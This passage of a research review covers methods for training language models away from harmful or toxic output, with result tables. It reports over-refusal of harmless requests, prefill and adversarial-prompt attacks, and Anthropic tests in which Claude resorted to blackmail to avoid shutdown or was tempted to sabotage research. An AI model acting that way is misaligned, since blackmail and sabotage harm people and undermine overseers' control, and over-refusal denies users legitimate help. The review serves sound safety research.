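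*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to "refusal triggers", which are harmless cues in harmful prompts. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but SFT makes a refusal more likely after the whole prompt, including the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". The model may then refuse other prompts that contain these phrases.

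To test this, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the harmful training prompts so that only the harmless parts remained. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely. The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which complies with most harmful requests, using the loss

L = α · (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on helpful answers).

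Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals only (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71.4%, though this fell to 45.4% when the rewrites dropped some of the original details. The model was thus still responding to the wording of the harmful prompts after the harm was gone.

Xue and colleagues based their remedy on this explanation. Instead of about 22,000 ordinary instructions, they used 248 harmless prompts that shared cues with the harmful ones, and paired them with helpful answers. They tried both sets of harmless examples with SFT, reinforcement learning, and a variant of SFT that puts a few agreeable words before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to agree. The table gives the share of prompts in each test.

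| Training | Harmless examples | Complied with harmful requests | Refused everyday requests | Refused school maths problems | Refused harmless requests that look harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, before training | None | 84.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% |
| SFT | Ordinary | 0% | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| SFT | Matched | 2.1% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary | 0.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% |
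| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 9.7% | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, before training | None | 62.4% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| SFT with a prefilled opening | Ordinary | 3.3% | 33.3% | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| SFT with a prefilled opening | Matched | 5.8% | 12.2% | 1.0% | 55.3% |

The Llama 2 rows are not directly comparable with the others, because Llama 2 is a different model and faced a harder test, in which an attacker supplies the first words of the reply. But SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same Llama 3 model. With ordinary examples, both nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but the SFT chatbot refused 95.8% of school maths problems, while the reinforcement learning chatbot refused none.

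Since reinforcement learning gives harmful replies a low score, this is evidence for penalties. It is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own replies and discourages it from drifting from the reference model, and either could have protected the maths answers. On harmless requests that look harmful, the penalty made almost no difference. The choice of examples mattered much more, since matched examples cut refusals from nearly 100% to less than 60% with both methods. A reward can also penalise needless refusals directly, as in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards.

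Matched examples increased compliance with harmful requests, most of all under reinforcement learning, where it rose from 0.3% to 9.7%. The measure is crude, however. Xue and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a thoughtful objection without one would count as compliance.

It is also odd that 22,000 ordinary examples did so little here, when 20,000 had preserved LLaMA's general ability. One possible reason is that Bianchi and colleagues mixed the refusals in with the ordinary examples, while Xue and colleagues weighted them separately in the loss, which can make a small set of refusals count for much more. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) still describes understanding of over-refusal as limited, even for models trained on correct labels.

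Stock refusal phrases may be part of the reason models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the safe replies in training data into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests and rarely became less safe. Models trained with stock refusals relied more on superficial features of a prompt than on its meaning.

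### Safety in the first few words

Stock phrases also limit how deeply safety training changes a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with the pretrained models they were built from, word by word, on harmful replies. The two differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few words. Later in the reply, the chatbot's predictions were close to the pretrained model's.

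This is possible because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If training makes the opening of a harmful reply 500 times less likely, the whole reply becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probabilities of all later words stay the same. The harmful-response rate then falls sharply, but the chatbot has little protection if a reply happens to start differently.

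Refusals make this shortcut easy to learn. A Llama 2 chatbot opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues supplied such an opening to the pretrained model, which had no safety training, its harmful-response rate fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the opening's wording. Human text seldom continues "I cannot" with compliance, so the model could already finish a refusal and only had to learn to start one.

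Penalties do not automatically solve this. In SFT, the training data contains no replies that begin harmfully and then become safe, because people do not naturally write them. In RLHF, a chatbot that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful text that could have followed another opening, so the reward model never gives that text a low score. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues mathematically that once the opening is fixed, the later words are largely predictable, so they contribute little to the gradient and most of the learning comes from the start of the reply.

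Qi and colleagues got deeper changes from good examples alone. They wrote 256 training examples in which a reply starts badly and then breaks off into a refusal, and counted only the refusal in the loss. The trained chatbot became much better at recovering from a bad beginning, even though nothing penalised the beginning itself. It also became slightly less useful, with an automatic judge preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Xue and colleagues tested a variant of SFT based on this method, and their results show that learning to break off a bad reply does not prevent over-refusal.

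A penalty can affect the later words of a harmful reply if it applies to the whole reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies it this way, lowering the probability of every rejected reply it trains on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that arranges the training in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Both versions penalise the same kind of reply, so the order of training matters as well as the penalty.

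Another approach, used in *ShallowDefend* (2026), is to have the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. Training mainly changes the words of the assessment. Chatbots may already have the knowledge needed for this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, even though the model keeps writing.

It is uncertain how widely the finding applies. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits shallow safety training in selected models, but that it does not establish that training after pretraining changes only style.

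### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has tried to get more out of good examples by including the reasons for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something plainly wrong to reach a goal. In one fictional scenario, Claude learns from a company's email that it is about to be shut down, and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Two others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

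Kutasov and colleagues think the behaviour came from pretraining and that later training failed to remove it. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI often go. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

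#### Similar temptations

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and does not give in. The average rate of misbehaviour across the three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new replies to the same kind of prompt, with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, openness and the role of AI. They removed this instruction before training the model on the replies. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also explained its values. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

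These gains did not extend to a separate automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

#### Advice to users

In the next set of examples, the user, rather than Claude, faced a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude, which had no tools in these conversations, gave a considered answer. One user had to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.

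This set contained only 3 million tokens, but it reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of similar temptations. The model trained on it also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in the automated audit. What the model learned about giving advice had carried over to its own actions, and the improvement extended beyond the three scenarios to other kinds of misbehaviour.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before training.

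#### Documents and stories

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write documents about the constitution, in the style of ordinary pretraining text, along with stories of AIs behaving well. Some stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, and few had anything to do with blackmail.

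They trained a pretrained model on these documents and stories, and then on a small, general set of conversations. The resulting model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. Scores on the automated audit and on questions about the constitution also improved. In a further experiment with a smaller model, these gains lasted through reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour, and the models that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

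Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason why such documents help. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then on identical examples, and the models adopted different values depending on the documents. A set of examples is usually consistent with several lessons. For example, a model could learn from the refusal of one video request that every request for a video is harmful. Giving the model reasons can help it learn the intended lesson.

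#### How far the lesson carries

The experiment with documents comes closest to a test of good text alone, because the model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Even so, earlier Claude models that had gone through preference training and reinforcement learning helped to write the training texts. The advice experiment started from Claude Sonnet 4, which had also gone through RLHF. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but it also trains those models with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning.

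The results are also limited evidence about offensive text. The scenarios test whether a model will commit blackmail or sabotage when given a reason to, and a model that has learned to reason well about such choices could still write a slur when a user asks for a joke. A similar test for offensive text would train one model on explanations of why insults do harm and another on refusals without explanations, then compare how often each writes abuse.

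Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to those in a test may not generalise well, and the results from their examples of resisted temptation support this. The advice examples did better, but the researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work and have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working in larger models.

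## Penalising offensive text compared with labelling it

A developer who does not want to rely on good examples alone can collect examples of offensive text and penalise the model for producing them. Alternatively, the developer can label the examples as bad, train the model on them like any other text, and ask it for good text when it is in use.

### Lowering the probability of one word

The best-known direct penalty began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the phrases in their model's output were repeats when it always chose the most likely next word, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, keeps the ordinary loss for wanted words and adds a term for each unwanted word:

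L = −α · log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the unwanted word and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is close to zero when the word is rare and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Suppose a sentence begins "You are an absolute", and the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6, "moron" 0.3 and "legend" 0.1. If the training data mark "idiot" as unwanted, one training step with α and the step size both set to 1 lowers its logit by 0.6 and raises those of "moron" by 0.45 and "legend" by 0.15. The probabilities become 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13, so most of the probability "idiot" loses goes to another insult. "Moron" becomes rarer only if the data contain examples that penalise it too.

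Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss. With α at 1, unlikelihood training changes each logit by p/(1 − p) times as much as gradient ascent does, where p is the probability of the penalised word. For a word with probability 0.99, gradient ascent takes 0.01 off the logit and unlikelihood training takes off 0.99. For a word with probability 0.01, the two numbers are swapped. Unlikelihood training therefore has a strong effect on a model that is reliably rude and a weaker one as the rudeness disappears, which should also limit the squeezing effect.

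*The Cringe Loss* tries to control where the probability goes. For each unwanted word, the method takes the model's most likely other words and picks one at random, in proportion to their probabilities. With s⁻ as the logit of the unwanted word and s⁺ as the logit of the alternative, the loss is

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

A training step lowers the logit of the offensive word and raises the logit of its alternative by the same amount, leaving all others unchanged. If the method picks "legend" as the alternative to "idiot", one step raises the probability of "legend" from 0.1 to 0.30. But three times out of four it would pick "moron", whose probability would then rise to 0.59. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on a model good enough to produce reasonable alternatives.

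The researchers tested the loss on BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, where people often answer abuse with abuse. They trained it further on safe and unsafe examples, then had it reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original chatbot's replies safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, and the CRINGE loss raised it to 94.5%. The share reached 99.9% when the researchers also trained the model on its own new replies, labelled by the classifier. Ordinary conversation did not get worse. Its score for word overlap with human replies went from 15.9 to 16.6 out of 100.

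The last figure is biased somewhat in the method's favour, because the same classifier labelled the extra training data and judged the replies. But a separate check with the Perspective tool also favoured the method. The comparison does not include a model trained further on the safe examples alone, so it shows that penalties work but not that they are necessary. The three published replies are polite but not very responsive. All begin with "I'm sorry", and one answers a user who hopes that some people will die by asking, "Do you have any hobbies to take your mind off of it?"

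### Tagging text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared a penalty with several alternatives during pretraining itself. They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. One model ignored these scores, and five others used them in different ways:

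| Method | Treatment of toxic text | Direct penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | Drops the most toxic documents and repeats the rest to make up the length | No |
| Conditional training | Learns toxic sentences after a "bad" tag | No |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of every word in a toxic sentence | Yes |
| Reward-weighted regression | Learns toxic sentences with less weight | No |
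| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights text by how its score compares with a prediction | No |

Conditional training splits each document into sentences and puts a tag before each one, "good" if its toxicity is below a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The threshold was strict, at about 0.06%, so many "bad" sentences must have been quite mild. The model then learns to predict all of the text, including the tags, with the ordinary pretraining loss. When someone uses the model, the software puts a "good" tag at the start and prevents the model from writing either tag.

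The method works because an ordinary model learns a mixture of good and bad text, and the tags separate the two. Labelling errors limit how well this works. If 40% of the next sentences in an angry discussion are insults, an ordinary model learns to write insults 40% of the time. When the classifier tags every insult as bad, no insults follow a "good" tag in the training data, so the model learns not to write them after that tag. When the classifier misses one insult in ten, the "good" sentences include 4 insults for every 60 polite remarks, and the model writes insults after a "good" tag about 6% of the time.

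Labelling offensive text involves no penalty, because training on an insult tagged "bad" makes the model more likely to produce that insult after a "bad" tag. The model could still produce it on request.

Without a prompt, the ordinary model's text had an average toxicity of 0.0141, almost thirteen times the 0.0011 for the model with tags. Filtering also worked well. The two weighted methods reduced toxicity only slightly and considerably reduced general ability. Reward weighting probably had so little effect because each sentence's weight was exp(−toxicity). Even a sentence that was certainly toxic kept 37% of the weight of a clean one, so the model still learned to imitate it.

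Conditional training also preserved ability best. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model trained with tags was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, while the model trained with the unlikelihood penalty was very inaccurate. Korbak and colleagues applied the penalty to every word of any sentence with a toxicity above about 0.08%, so they penalised words like "you" and "are" as well as insults. This may explain the model's inaccuracy. However, the tags made the model's writing somewhat less varied.

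### When someone provokes the model

The penalty worked better than tags against adversarial prompts. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write the beginnings of sentences that a model was likely to complete offensively. In each of ten rounds, they gave InstructGPT some of the most effective prompts so far and had it write more. The most effective prompts led to an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the model with tags and 0.008 for the model with the unlikelihood penalty. The penalised model also resisted a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

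A likely reason is that the attack puts a "good" tag before an abusive sentence opening, a combination that hardly occurs in training. The tag favours polite text, but what the model has learned about abusive sentences makes an abusive ending more likely. The unlikelihood penalty lowers the probability of the offensive words whatever tag comes first. However, the penalised model scored poorly on LAMBADA, so it may have produced fewer offensive continuations under attack partly because it had become worse at continuing any text.

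The penalty's advantage did not extend to other tasks. When the unwanted text was personal information, such as email addresses, unlikelihood training barely helped, and the resulting model was the easiest of all to provoke. A penalty on individual words may suit personal information badly because ordinary writing needs the same names and digits, whereas slurs are unwelcome almost everywhere. No method made a model fully safe. Toxicity kept rising from round to round and showed no sign of levelling off after ten.

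Later work has tried to make labels harder to override. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that an ordinary model in effect guesses what kind of text it is reading and continues accordingly, so whoever writes the prompt controls the guess. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters that receives its labels through a separate input, which the text cannot change. The model has 844 labels for different features of the coming text, instead of two tags, because a developer who starts with a few hand-picked tags must repeat the pretraining to add others. It followed its labels under adversarial prompts that overrode ordinary instructions in comparable models. The tests covered steering in general, so they do not show how this approach would compare with penalising offensive text.

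### Learning good behaviour from the start

Korbak and colleagues tested the usual practice of correcting a model only after pretraining by taking the ordinary model after half or 90% of its pretraining and tagging only the remaining text. Neither version became as clean as the model trained with tags throughout, and introducing the tags later gave worse results. For personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth.

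The models that started late also saw fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of their number. It also provides little evidence about RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning as a late correction but left it out because they could not get competitive results.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar advantage in models about fourteen times as large, with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning tag through harmful passages in the pretraining data. As the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, followed by training on school maths problems, which often weakens safety. Afterwards, it complied with about 8% of harmful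 requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tags only after pretraining.

The best time to start can depend on how the model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but varied when they began during 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Models using the search procedure were safest when the tags were there from the first token. With ordinary text generation, the safest models had first seen only safe text for 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the researchers added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety.

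### Removing toxic text

Labels may work because they keep bad text apart from good, and deleting the bad text might be a simpler way to do that. Filtering was a strong method against toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' small models. But those experiments measured how toxic the models' own text was, and a chatbot also has to recognise harmful requests and respond well to them.

Deletion alone made the results worse on that measure. Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety and trained one model on only the safest part. They trained further models by adding other kinds of text in turn, and gave every model the same safety and maths training as before. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

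| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
| --- | --- |
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Together, these additions cut compliance by about half, and none of them is a penalty. The models that Maini and colleagues compared all looked almost equally safe before the maths training, so testing them straight after safety training would not have revealed the difference. Sam and colleagues also found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any safety training.

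A model can also work out harmful information from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text about a small invented medical world, where a passage might warn that a certain drug leads to heart failure. They removed every statement that started from a harmful outcome and named a drug that causes it. When an attacker supplied the start of the reply, the model still answered 30.6% of requests for ways to hurt someone. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes reduced that rate to close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from about 73% to 54%. Keeping the warnings and adding a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage worked better, because the model learned to judge what it had just written. It answered 7.6% of the harmful requests, and its accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

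Filtering may suit dangerous knowledge better than offensive language. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can still learn to refuse questions about a subject, such as medicine, after researchers have removed it word by word from the pretraining data. To refuse, the model only has to distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar material. Toxicity is harder to recognise because toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words, and earlier studies found that models exposed to less toxicity were worse at detecting it.

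*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out text about misbehaving AI made little difference once the models had gone through the usual training after pretraining. Developers still combine filtering with later training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual and other unsuitable content out of the pretraining data, then using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach safety.

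*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to correct later. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on filtered web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for responses to two sets of prompts.

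| Later correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic. Toxicity was also easier to detect in the internal activity of the 4chan-trained model, which may make it easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities.

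The comparison between SFT and DPO is especially relevant to penalties because SFT trains a model to imitate good replies, while DPO also lowers the probability of rejected ones. In the model with clean pretraining data, DPO did no better overall than SFT. In the model pretrained partly on 4chan text, toxicity was about a quarter lower after DPO than after SFT on one set of prompts and half as high on the other. The DPO data were general comparisons of replies, not judgements of toxicity, so a penalty aimed at abuse might have a larger effect. The benefit of toxic data was limited, as DPO left the model more toxic with 20% of 4chan text than with 10%.

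## Training on harmful examples alone

Harmful replies are often cheaper to collect than good ones. Users report them for free and red-teamers can provoke thousands, whereas a good reply to a question about suicide needs a careful writer. A developer might therefore train a model only on examples of what it should not say. The idea comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records or a copyrighted book, without training a new model from scratch.

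### Gradient ascent on harmful replies

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to make harmful replies less likely. They argue that a single harmful answer can destroy a user's trust even after many good ones, so a developer with little money should stop the harm first. By that standard, a blank or nonsensical reply to a harmful question is a success.

Their main experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small pretrained model, and harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent alone, the model's loss on the harmful answers had risen sharply, but it still responded to a question about insults with an insult. The loss may have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour because the penalty applies to the particular answers in the data, and a question about insults has many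 other offensive answers. After about 1,000 batches, the model had stopped giving harmful answers, but its answers no longer made sense. When the researchers asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated "### Answer:" over and over.

They therefore added two terms to protect ordinary text. The full loss is

L = −ε₁ · (loss on harmful answers) + ε₂ · (loss on random answers) + ε₃ · KL(p₀ ‖ p),

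where the three ε's are weights that the developer chooses. The minus sign makes the harmful answers less likely. The random answers come from ordinary questions, and the model learns to give them in response to harmful ones. They have nothing to do with the question, but they are grammatical, so the model keeps practising coherent sentences while it unlearns the harmful ones.

At each token of the answer to an ordinary question, the KL term compares the trained model's probabilities p with the original model's probabilities p₀. Yao and colleagues used KL(p₀ ‖ p), whereas RLHF usually uses KL(p ‖ p₀). Their version penalises the model heavily for making ordinary words much less likely. For example, if training reduces a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, that token adds 0.5 × log(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1, to KL(p₀ ‖ p), but almost nothing to KL(p ‖ p₀). Using this KL term protected the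 model better than simply training it on ordinary answers. The ordinary examples also had to have the same format as the harmful ones, because otherwise the model could learn to write nonsense after anything that looked like a question.

The table shows results for harmful questions that the model had not seen in training, and a reward model's scores for its answers to ordinary questions (higher is better). All three gradient ascent models were trained with the KL term.

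| Training | Harmful-response rate | Share of distinct tokens in replies to harmful questions | Score on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 80% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 38% | 81% | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 88% | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 3% | 10% | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 7% | 82% | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent with a template refusal | 3% | 82% | −3.26 |

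Gradient ascent produced the lowest harmful-response rate in about 2% of the computing time that RLHF needed. On the 200 test questions, it gave nine fewer harmful replies than RLHF. Larger models gave similar results, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 51.5% to 1%.

But the small model did it by writing mostly blank space or repeated characters, so only a tenth of the tokens in its replies were distinct (second column). For a company that wants a chatbot, this is hardly better than switching the model off whenever someone asks a harmful question.

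The template version fixed this by replacing the random answers with one sentence, "I can't assist it." The model was as safe as before and its replies were readable. However, this version combines a penalty on harmful answers with supervised fine-tuning on a refusal, so it still trains the model on a good example. Producing that example took almost no work, since the same sentence was used for every harmful question.

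The experiment also did not test the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where refusal training most often fails. The ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that do not sound dangerous, and the protective term used questions from the same set. A model that wrote blanks after any mention of killing, even in a question about killing a Linux process, could have scored just as well.

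### Why gradient ascent collapses

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the collapse to the loss itself. Gradient ascent minimises log p(y⁻), where y⁻ is the unwanted reply. This loss falls towards minus infinity as the reply's probability approaches zero, so training never reaches a minimum. The steps do not shrink either. When the reply has almost disappeared, a step of size 1 still lowers its logit by nearly 1. In a real network, the parameters behind that reply also produce ordinary text, and every further step disturbs them for no benefit.

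Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss and removes the preferred reply. What remains is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + [p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The weight starts at 1, when p and p₀ are equal, and shrinks as training makes the reply less likely. With β at 1, it is 0.18 once the reply is ten times less likely than under the reference model, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely.

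The example of the chatbot with three possible replies shows the difference. The table gives the probability of each reply at the start and over ten steps of training against the insult, with β and the step size both set to 1.

| Steps | Insult (gradient ascent) | Helpful answer (gradient ascent) | Insult (NPO) | Helpful answer (NPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
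| 3 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

For the first three steps, both methods make the helpful answer more likely. Gradient ascent then keeps penalising the insult at full strength even though its probability is already close to zero, and each update favours the refusal, which is already the most likely reply. By the tenth step, the chatbot refuses 99.9% of the time. With NPO, it refuses 76% of the time by then and still answers helpfully about as often as at the start. NPO slows the squeezing effect but doesn't reverse it, because its loss has no term that favours the helpful answer over the refusal.

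The choice of β matters more for long replies than this example suggests. If each token of a 100-token reply becomes 5% less likely, the whole reply becomes more than a hundred times less likely. With β at 1, the penalty would therefore almost stop after only a small change in each token's probability. With β at 0.1, the weight does not fall to 0.02 until each token has lost about 37% of its probability. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

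Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Increasing the steps from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore moves the parameters about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but under NPO it adds only about as much distance as increasing them from 100 to 1,000.

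To test the method, the researchers taught a Llama 2 chatbot facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they tried to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with further training on the remaining authors came close to matching a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, while largely preserving the chatbot's general ability. The extra training also improved forgetting, unless it was weighted too heavily. Chatbots trained with gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish, while those trained with this version of NPO wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts.

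A fluent wrong answer is fine when the aim is to hide an author's birthplace, but less obviously so when someone asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent that does not require the developer to specify a replacement answer. This is convenient for a developer without good examples, but the replacement then depends on what the model was already likely to say.

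### Good replies from the model itself

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) wanted to use human labels only for bad replies, because the "preferred" reply in a comparison may only be the less bad of the two. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Yao and colleagues also used, both replies are unsafe in 47% of the pairs. A model that imitates the preferred replies will therefore learn some harmful ones. This may partly explain why SFT did so little for OPT-1.3B.

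The researchers' method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), keeps the penalty from DPO but replaces the preferred reply with several replies that the model wrote itself. The loss is

L = −log σ( (β/K) · Σ log[p(yᵢ)/p₀(yᵢ)] − α · log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] ),

where the sum runs over K of the model's own replies yᵢ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. These replies act as anchors, since the model has to keep them likely while it moves away from y⁻. Averaging also limits the damage from a bad anchor. In the main experiment K was 11, so each reply contributed only an eleventh of the upward push.

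The anchors came from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA that can follow instructions but has little safety training. Duan and colleagues gave it 14,016 prompts, repeating each one 11 times with a different moral instruction. One instruction was to avoid anything dangerous, illegal, racist or sexist, and another was to answer in the tone of a caring friend or therapist. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the 154,176 replies, along with one human-labelled bad reply for each prompt. Constitutional AI gets its good examples in a similar way, and the researchers based their instructions on it.

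The researchers compared D2O with simpler methods and with versions of D2O that had one part removed. Reward models scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Good replies | Penalised replies | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| SFT | Human-preferred | None | −0.35 | −12.18 |
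| SFT | Its own, with moral instructions | None | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| Gradient ascent | None for harmful prompts | Human-labelled | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| D2O without anchors | None | Human-labelled | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| DPO | Human-preferred | Human-labelled | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| D2O without moral instructions | Its own, without instructions | Human-labelled | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| DPO | Its own, with moral instructions | Human-labelled | −2.97 | −11.88 |
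| D2O | Its own, with moral instructions | Human-labelled | −4.27 | −13.17 |

Gradient ascent barely reduced harmfulness. Duan and colleagues attribute this to collapse, but the model's helpfulness hardly changed, and neither did its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (38.61% before training, 38.63% after). It seems more likely that the model had not trained for long enough. Yao and colleagues had to continue training after the loss on harmful answers had risen sharply, for three to five times as many batches as it took to reach that point.

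Without anchors, the D2O loss becomes the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. This row is therefore a test of a bounded penalty on harmful text with no good examples, and the penalty worked moderately well. Its harmfulness score of −0.91 is close to the −1.02 that DPO achieved with human-preferred replies. In that comparison, the preferred replies, many of them unsafe, added little to the effect of the penalty. But the model became less helpful than the untrained one.

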